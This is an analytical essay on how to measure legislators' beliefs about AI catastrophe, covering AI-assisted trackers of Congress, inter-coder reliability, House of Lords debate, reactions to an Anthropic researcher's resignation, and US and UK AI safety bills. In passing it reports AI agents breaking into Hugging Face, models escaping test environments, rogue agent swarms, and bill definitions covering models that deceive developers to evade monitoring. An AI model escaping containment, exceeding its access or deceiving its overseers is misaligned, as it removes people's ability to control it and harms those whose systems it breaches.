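The choice of question also affects how partisan Congress looks. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed". Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical. Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, as *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, gave Republicans an average of 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, with higher scores indicating more enthusiasm for AI. Yet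 Roe found no clear partisan difference in who took AGI seriously. These findings are compatible because a Democrat can criticise AI because of electricity bills, and a Republican can be enthusiastic about it because they expect it to become extremely powerful.

### Members who have said nothing

Roe left the 151 members without quotes out of the graphs, treating their views as missing. Reading Amram's 42 senators as 42% of the Senate instead groups silent senators with those who dismiss the danger. If the 384 members with quotes averaged 30 out of 100 for concern, Congress would average 30 with the silent members left out, but about 22 with them scored as zero.

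The number of members counted as silent also depends on how thorough the search is. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members, leaving 279 unclassified, nearly twice as many as in Roe's search. Some of those 279 had presumably made statements that Claude would have found.

A member's silence also doesn't show which way they lean. The ranking member who told Solender that the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was wrong spoke anonymously, so a tracker would have no record of that scepticism. It would also have no record of the views of a member who expected a catastrophe but stayed silent for fear of ridicule.

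Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their classification was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Communications staff for Democrats classified as critical soon called to say that their bosses had more nuanced views, and Mathur ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. One of those reclassified was Dave Min of California, who had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not think properly about AI. His emailed statement praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety concerns.

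Asking members about their grades can correct a tracker's mistakes, but it also lets press officers try to change the grades. Min's remark at a roundtable may be closer to what he thinks than a statement written for a journalist who was about to label him. Almost all the complaints were that a grade made a member look too hostile to AI, which suggests that many Democratic offices saw that reputation as a liability. Among Republicans, the only request for a change came from a staffer who wanted the boss listed as very positive instead of mixed.

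### Model errors and the missing second coder

A language model can invent a quotation, attribute it to the wrong person or miss its context. Roe checked every quotation in the post and many of the others, and reported that such errors were very rare, though there was at least one minor mistake. This check can't find quotations that the model missed.

The grades are harder to verify than the quotations. Roe labelled the Republican senator Josh Hawley safety-pilled and illustrated this with his claim that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Hawley was objecting to an ideology, which a person could do while thinking AI physically harmless. Roe labelled Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman, "maybe" safety-pilled because he had recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Roe's full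 data may contain better evidence for both labels.

Small error rates matter a great deal when few people belong in a category. Suppose that only ten of the 384 members with quotes took AGI seriously, and that GPT-4o identified all ten but wrongly added 3% of the other 374. Its list would have 21 names, as many as Roe's, and 11 of them would be wrong.

Researchers who code texts usually have two people grade the same material separately and then measure how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so they often report Cohen's kappa:

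κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose Amram and a second person each gave 42 of the 100 senators an A or a B, and agreed for 80 of the 100 on whether the senator belonged in that group. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 51%, so kappa would be about 0.59. Even with 80% agreement, each coder would have given an A or a B to ten senators who did not get one from the other.

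Neither Roe nor Amram reports a check of this kind. Amram reviewed the Senate grades after Claude had assigned them and changed only a few. This catches glaring mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a grade is likely to find reasons to agree with it. DConAI.org, another tracker whose builders grade members of Congress on AI, could provide an independent comparison. Amram has proposed merging the projects, and it would be worth comparing their grades before any merger.

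### One quotation under both rubrics

Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat on Roe's list, said that experts who helped create AI call it "an existential threat to humanity". She added, "We might want to listen."

The quotation is about humanity and not just the United States, as Roe's rubric requires for a high score. But the score depends on what the politician *thinks*, and Wasserman Schultz attributes the claim to experts. A grader might give her 90 if they read her last sentence as agreement, or 30 if they read it only as a suggestion that Congress hold a hearing. Roe described her, without qualification, as safety-pilled.

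Amram's standard is easier to meet, because telling colleagues to listen to a warning is a way of taking it seriously. The quotation probably deserves at least a B. An A is harder to justify if Van Hollen's sentence is the model, since he stated the risk as fact in his own voice. Another grader could reasonably give her an A for using the word "existential", a word Van Hollen did not use.

Neither grade measures how likely Wasserman Schultz thinks extinction is. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end would be too high to ignore. He was not giving his own estimate, but a member who did put the chance at 0.1% could make the same argument and earn a high grade. That member would agree with the majority of national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, who put the chance of extinction below 1%.

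Statements in which members explain their own reasoning are better evidence. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, has said that he became "much more worried" over five years. He compared AI algorithms to living organisms, many of which evolved to deceive. He seems to have little to gain by inventing a change of mind and such a specific reason for it. Roe noticed that three of the members most concerned about safety, Foster, Beyer and Ted Lieu, had technical backgrounds. Three members are too few to support Roe's conclusion that people who know the technology fear it. Members who understand AI also talk about it more, so a tracker finds more of their statements.

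### Borrowed words in the House of Lords

A lawmaker's recorded words can also come partly from someone else. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate in the House of Lords on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech". He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. ControlAI has also campaigned for both bans.

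Twelve peers spoke before the minister replied. Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Ritchie all cited the 2023 statement on extinction signed by AI company heads. These three and Baroness Cass also quoted or cited leading figures at Anthropic. Cass told the committee she could leave out some of her quotations because earlier speakers had used them. Ritchie credited "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" for her understanding that nobody was close to a technical solution.

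A tracker would count four peers as worried, but their evidence may have come largely from one briefing. It could also have come from newspapers or from the Lords Library, which had prepared notes for the debate. Only Fairfax and Ritchie acknowledged ControlAI's help, and nothing suggests that the others had to disclose any help they received. American politicians rarely say who drafted their speeches, so a tracker of Congress is even less likely to spot shared material.

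A lawmaker can get help with a speech and still mean it. Fairfax said that he had worried about AI since reading a book on it as a young man, and that he had spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties and again two years before this debate. ControlAI seems to have found someone who already agreed with it and supplied him with arguments. Ritchie attributed her understanding to the briefings, so the campaign may have created part of her belief.

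Cass was the most candid about where her concern came from, saying, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". Like Wasserman Schultz, she relied on other people's judgement, but she also adopted their worry as her own. She thought Fairfax's estimate that five years remained to act was optimistic.

A search for worried peers would miss the other speeches. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever lead to human-level AI and spoke mainly about power cuts and damaged undersea cables. Baroness Kidron thought the risk from dependence on American technology companies would arrive long before any dramatic accident. Replying for the government, Lord Leong said that the MI5 chief's warning about AI evading human control was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". He accepted that AGI might arrive by 2030, as some experts believe, but gave no view on extinction.

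### September 2026 in Washington

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic offers a rare chance to see what prompts American lawmakers to speak. On Tuesday 8 September he posted on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked at the company for four months and, according to Solender, gave up his equity. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed publicly. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

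By the next day, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) had reported criticism of Congress for ignoring such warnings, and by Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked for a special session of Congress. On the television programme *The View*, the Republican senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" that he was working on with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was more cautious. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking.

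These statements express different degrees of belief. Sanders's proposal only makes sense if superintelligence is very dangerous. Kelly's sentence could come from a senator who fears extinction or one who worries about hackers. Coxon's warning reported what developers believe, so a politician could repeat it accurately without endorsing it.

News reports also made the warning less precise. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports Coxon as saying that AI could kill everyone "within a decade", which means by 2036 instead of by the end of 2029 or 2030. A model that took its quotations from such reports could grade a politician's reply to Coxon against a deadline that Coxon did not give.

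President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He opposed strict regulation of AI, which gave him a reason to play down the danger. At a defence conference, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, presented in well-written tweets. He said competition, cooperation within the industry and communication with the government could reduce the risks. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, having designated the company a supply chain risk, and he told the conference that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other providers. He may have been sincere, but he also had a reason to belittle people from Anthropic.

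Others avoided the question of danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). In The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*) suggested that heavy spending by Anthropic and OpenAI might be the real reason for a slowdown, and that Democrats could use existing laws instead of panicking.

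Lawmakers agreed that something should happen but not on what. A week after Coxon's post, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, and on 25 September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement. At the end of the month, AI company leaders signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", according to another *Media Monitor* digest. The accord could mean that Trump had become more worried or that he wanted to relieve pressure for a law.

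Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. This will make officials' statements harder to grade. An official who warns about the risks of Super Intelligence may now mean either a system far more capable than any human or a faulty program for sorting benefit claims.

Lawmakers continued to voice concern after the election. On 19 November, 26 House members launched an informal group called the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In its press release, the group warned of "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security", citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent in July and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had escaped from test environments. Seven of the founders were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation (Smalley, 2026,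 *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Two of the three co-chairs, Moran and Beyer, were on Roe's January list, but the third, George Whitesides, was not.

### Why lawmakers spoke when they did

Perhaps lawmakers learned something new. The claim was familiar, because the heads of the main AI companies had endorsed a warning about extinction in 2023. But a chief executive who calls a product dangerous may also be advertising its power, whereas Coxon gave up money to say it, and Hubinger attached a number and a deadline. AI agents had also acted outside their limits in the July break-in. A legislator who had discounted the warnings as marketing would have had good reason to reconsider.

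Some lawmakers may instead have felt free to say what they already thought. Solender, BNN Bloomberg and The Korea Daily name 14 members who called for action or were working on it. Four of them (Lieu, Sanders, Moran and Hawley) were on Roe's list in January, so they had been taking advanced AI seriously for months at least. The other ten may have been newly alarmed or privately worried all along, and their September statements don't show which. Reporters also tend to call members known for their interest in a subject, so the 14 are not representative.

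The coming midterms gave members a third reason to speak. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, wrote that lawmakers wanted guardrails in place before the vote. But the House had only four days in session left by then, and many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans "should be ashamed" for doing nothing. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained in September that the Speaker didn't care about regulating AI. He had been just as impatient for action in his interview with Mathur, but about the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Coxon's warning may have given him a new argument for a position he already held.

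Voters rewarded concern about AI, or at least about data centres. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, reports an NBC News poll in which nearly a quarter of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their choice for Congress and another third called them a major factor. Those voters favoured Democrats by 64% to 34%. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll doesn't show how many voters had extinction in mind.

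Mesa also describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had built largely with Claude to track colleagues' posts and draft lines for him. A September memo from the program advised Jeffries to pursue hearings "rather than a bill" and to avoid echoing Coxon, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. His office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. Jeffries had told ABC that month that Congress needed "to begin to act urgently". The memo shows that lawmakers could have political reasons to say less as well as more, but it is not evidence of what Jeffries believes.

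In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar. That would fit any of the three explanations, because Coxon's post could have strengthened private belief (*b*), raised the gain from speaking (*g*) and lowered the cost (*c*) in the same week.

Lawmakers' behaviour after the election is more informative, especially for Republicans. Opportunism is a poor explanation for the seven Republicans who joined the caucus, because they had just been through an election and were going against their own president's position. It is still a plausible explanation for Democrats, who had won with the support of voters worried about AI and now had promises to keep.

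Retiring members would make a better test, because they had no votes to win in November. If they spoke up in September as often as colleagues in close races, the election probably had little effect on how often members spoke. A researcher could compare the two groups using dated posts on X, but this would not show whether the retiring members had changed their minds or had stopped worrying about how they sounded.

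## Bills, amendments and votes

Recorded votes have mostly been worse evidence than speeches of what legislators believe about AI catastrophe, because legislatures have held very few votes in which catastrophe was the main question. Members usually vote on a package, and the other things in it often matter more to them. Votes should otherwise be better evidence, because a member of Congress can delete a post on X or explain it away but cannot take back a recorded vote, which opponents can put in advertisements, donors can look up, and party leaders can punish.

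### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, and the Senate version tied federal broadband money to compliance. The vote does not show that nearly every senator thought AI was dangerous.

The senators gave other reasons. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians' voices until Congress passed its own laws. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Ed Markey, another Democrat, accused the moratorium's supporters of selling out children to enrich technology billionaires. Ron Johnson, a Republican, thought the federal government should leave such matters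 to the states. Ted Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed and he was certain to lose. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The House had passed the same budget bill in May, with the moratorium in it, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but later admitted that she had not known it contained the moratorium, and said she would have voted no if she had. Someone who scored the House and Senate votes as votes on AI would conclude that the House was relaxed about it and that the Senate, less than six weeks later, was deeply alarmed.

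### How much a vote or a signature on a bill should count

Likelihood ratios show how little the Senate vote reveals. All the percentages in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of legislators are "believers", who privately expect an AI catastrophe. Updating that 30% after seeing what a legislator does means converting it to odds (30 to 70, or 0.43), multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting the result back to a percentage.

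| What the legislator does | Believers who do it | Others who do it | Likelihood ratio | Chance the legislator is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes yes in a near-unanimous vote | 98% | 97% | 1.01 | 30.2% |
| Votes no in the same vote | 2% | 3% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Cosponsors a bill on AI catastrophe | 20% | 5% | 4 | 63% |
| Does not cosponsor it | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |

A yes vote barely changes the estimate of a legislator's belief. A no vote changes it more, but only one senator voted no, and the size of the change depends on a guess that 2% of believers and 3% of non-believers would vote that way. If those figures were reversed, a no vote would be evidence of belief.

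Cosponsoring, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill, is much more informative. In a legislature of 1,000 people with 300 believers, 60 believers and 35 others would cosponsor. Believers would make up 63% of the cosponsors, so the cosponsors' names are worth recording. But believers would also make up about 27% of the 905 who did not sign, which is close to their 30% share of the whole legislature, so we can infer almost nothing about a legislator's beliefs from a missing name.

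A member's absence from a bill's list of cosponsors is weak evidence that they disagree with it, because most members cosponsor few of the bills they agree with. They may not have been asked, or they may prefer a rival bill. Absence from real campaigns is weak evidence too, as the British amendment discussed below shows.

The ratio of 4 would also vary from bill to bill. It would be higher for a bill that only a frightened person would sign and lower for one that offers something to everybody. Judging a particular bill requires looking at what it would do and what its sponsors say they want from it.

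### Who decides what gets a vote

Members can vote only on what their leaders bring to the floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The day before, seven Democrats and three Republicans had asked House leaders to advance AI legislation "before true catastrophes occur", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). They seem to have meant attacks on critical infrastructure and the financial system, the examples in their letter. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

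The AI bills that do pass tend to address issues other than catastrophe. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who made them. The Senate passed it in January 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that records no individual votes for researchers to count.

House members can force a vote on a bill that the leadership has blocked if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. A Republican who signed one for a bill on AI catastrophe would be defying both the Speaker and the president, so the signature would be far better evidence of the member's beliefs than a yes vote on a bill the leadership supported. No AI safety bill appears to have reached that stage.

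In Britain, the government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, and party whips tell MPs how to vote. An MP who votes with the whip may only be showing party loyalty.

### Measures that name catastrophe or superintelligence

Nine measures come closest to asking legislators about catastrophe directly.

| Measure | Main sponsors | What it does or would do | Position in early December 2026 |
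|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Require safety plans and a way to shut down the costliest models | Passed, then vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Requires published safety plans and incident reports | Law since September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes (Democrats) | Requires safety plans and incident reports | Signed in December 2025 after changes |
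| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One Republican, one Democrat | Create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI | No floor vote reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Require independent audits of the largest developers | No floor vote reported |
| Sanders–Casar bill | One independent, one Democrat | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | No floor vote reported |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | One Republican, one Democrat | Make developers take reasonable care to prevent harm | Talks stalled in September |
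| UK amendment NC12 | Alex Sobel (Labour), with 11 co-sponsors from three parties | Let ministers shut down AI in an emergency | No vote reported |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Alex Sobel (Labour) | Ban superintelligence | Government opposed; no vote reported |

### California and New York

SB 1047 was the first prominent attempt to legislate against AI catastrophe in the United States. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its "critical harms" included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million from, for example, an AI-assisted biological weapon. The California Senate first passed it in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Wiener then weakened it to satisfy critics, dropping a proposed new regulator. The Senate passed this milder version in August by 30 votes to 9. The extra no votes probably reflect the summer campaign against the bill by technology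 companies and investors, rather than senators becoming less worried about catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when a small model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. But he also agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If he meant it, we can't infer his view of the danger from his veto.

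Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise the alarm. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as for SB 1047, although the two bills had very different requirements. Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats, so the party balance predicts both results fairly well without knowing what senators think about AI.

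New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The Senate had only 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted yes. That bipartisanship is impressive, but a vote of 58 to 1 has the same weakness as one of 99 to 1. Legislators also voted for a stronger law than the one New York now has. Their version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul got that prohibition removed before she would sign.

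Illinois has since joined them, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September 2026 California also became the first state to set rules for independent auditors of AI. OpenAI announced its support around the time Newsom's office said he had signed the law, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026). A vote for a law is weaker evidence of what a politician believes when the regulated companies approve of it, because the vote carries less political risk.

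### Catastrophe at fifty casualties

Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "catastrophic risk", its central term, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. SB 53 uses the same thresholds. The threshold in IST's survey of security practitioners is 10 million deaths, which is 200,000 times as high. A legislator could therefore sponsor the FRONTIER Act because they expect a bad cyberattack on a hospital network, while considering anything worse implausible.

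The definition does cover the mechanism that worries people who expect extinction, since an incident can qualify if a model evades the control of its developer or user. Developers would also have to respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. So the drafters took loss of control seriously enough to write it into law, though at a scale far below extinction.

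The bill's requirements depend on a developer's size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. If a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a legislator could believe that a model carried a 5% chance of disaster and still think it passed this test.

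*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes statements from all six sponsors, whose reasons vary a good deal. Only the two lead sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, used the phrase "catastrophic risk", and none of the six mentioned extinction or superintelligence. The two leads also wanted clear national rules for developers. Scott Franklin, a Republican, praised the bill for sparing small companies "unnecessary federal red tape" and named no danger. Erin Houchin, another Republican, cited that week's escape from a test environment and the need to stay ahead of adversaries. The Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect.

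The ratio of 4 in the example above looks too high for Franklin but may be about right for Subramanyam. A researcher who used the same ratio for both sponsors would be ignoring the better evidence, which is what each man said about the bill.

Sponsors in Congress often recruit equal numbers of colleagues from each party so that neither party can dismiss the bill. Having three members from each party looks like that kind of arrangement, so the even split doesn't show that the parties are equally concerned, either.

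The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger package, the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, including parts of California's. Splitting off the part on frontier models made the later bill a clearer test of opinion, though it is still meant to create one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

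One of the sponsors, the California Democrat Scott Peters, was among eight members of Congress who in August 2024 urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two years later he sponsored a federal bill on the same subject, saying that it had "clear, uniform" standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". He may have become more worried in between, but his preference for federal over state rules would explain both actions without any change in belief.

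### Rogue agents and AI oligarchs

A bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system. The programme would have to study loss of control and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. It would also look at threats to civil liberties, competition and jobs. Hawley's stated concerns when introducing the bill were national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

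A year later their emphasis had changed. In a letter asking leaders for a vote, which Solender quotes, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about AI's power to damage computer networks. They were still describing hacking, so the bill, which has a clause on superintelligence, goes further than their public argument for it. The bill alone doesn't show whether the two senators think superintelligence is a serious prospect but expect hacking to persuade colleagues more easily, or whether their staff wrote the clause to cover every possibility.

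The most far-reaching bill, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares the prison term with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

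Such penalties suggest real alarm, but the bill also serves Sanders's lifelong campaign against concentrated wealth. According to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors opened their announcement by promising to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. A colleague could therefore cosponsor the bill out of concern about billionaires' power or about uncontrollable AI. The likelihood ratio for cosponsorship is still probably higher than for the FRONTIER Act, because members of Congress have many easier ways to attack billionaires.

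Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill's text does not fit its stated purpose because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, a legislator who fears superintelligence could still vote no to avoid outlawing products that millions of people use. Sanders might reply that today's systems are already dangerous enough to justify a pause.

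### The bill that was not ready

Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar had the best chance of producing a law in 2026. Thune told Reuters in July that their bill would address "catastrophic risks". By September, negotiators were discussing a legal duty for AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

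That combination would make it almost impossible to infer a senator's beliefs from a vote on the bill. A senator who thinks AI catastrophe is nonsense might vote yes to get rid of California's rules, while one who takes it seriously might vote no to keep them. If, say, 50% of believers and 60% of others voted yes, a yes vote would be slight evidence that a senator was not a believer. Most of the senators who voted to protect state laws in 2025 would also have to decide whether to override them.

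Thune said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). On the same day, President Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. Senators had already disagreed over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) then reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill, said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. There is no sign that one had taken place by early December.

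Legislators have made other proposals instead. A bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to build in a human-operated kill switch. In October Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

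These and the four federal bills described above make seven efforts. Counting Cruz as a negotiator, 19 members of Congress lead them, and none leads more than one, even among those most active on AI safety. Some of the bills may have further cosponsors, but the lack of overlap among leaders suggests that a name missing from a bill is weak evidence of what that member believes.

Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Researchers can then see which members sign on to a bill when their own party controls the agenda.

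### Two British attempts

British legislators have had two measures to support, both from Sobel and drafted by or with ControlAI. The first, amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have given ministers emergency powers to order a data centre or an AI system to shut down in an "AI security or operational emergency". lgonza summarises the definition of such an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life. Ministers would also have had to report on possible causes of these emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

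An MP worried only about a hostile state hacking the power grid could have supported almost all of the amendment. Its 11 co-sponsors came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, and at least two of them, John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne, had signed ControlAI's statement. Even if all 11 had signed it, 33 of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list did not co-sponsor the amendment. Counting only co-sponsors would miss these MPs, who had publicly supported a call for binding regulation.

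The House had not considered NC12 by May 2026, and no later vote on it seems to have been reported. The lack of a vote would not be unusual, because the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs debate at this stage and proposers withdraw many of them without a vote.

Sobel's second attempt was the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which he introduced on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives a backbencher a short speech to argue for a new law. The bill's definition of its target, quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers AI that could seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Building such a system would be a crime punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

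The sponsor's reasons closely match the text of this bill. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and described it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Both the speech and the bill's definition are about loss of control and national security. Neither mentions extinction in the parts quoted, so the bill is better evidence that Sobel fears losing control than that he expects everyone to die. The close match is also less surprising because a campaign group drafted the bill.

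The government said it did not support the bill. Stan gave 13 November as the date for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, but no published report seems to describe a debate or vote that day. It was a Friday, when the Commons takes backbenchers' bills in order of priority, with Ten Minute Rule bills behind those whose sponsors won a place in the annual ballot. If time runs out, a single MP can stop a bill by calling out "object". The official record does not name that MP, so a bill can fail without anyone having to take a position on superintelligence.

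In Britain, even a bill's list of sponsors is of limited use for measuring what MPs believe. A Commons bill can name at most 12 MPs, including the one in charge of it, so at least 638 of the 650 MPs could not have been named on Sobel's bill, whatever they believed. More than 70 MPs and peers soon signed the letter supporting it.

### Why a believer might vote no

Newsom vetoed a bill while accepting the danger it addressed, and organisations that campaign on that danger can also reject particular remedies. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and called for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. A senator who agreed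 with the whole letter could still vote against the Thune–Klobuchar bill if it fell short of those requests.

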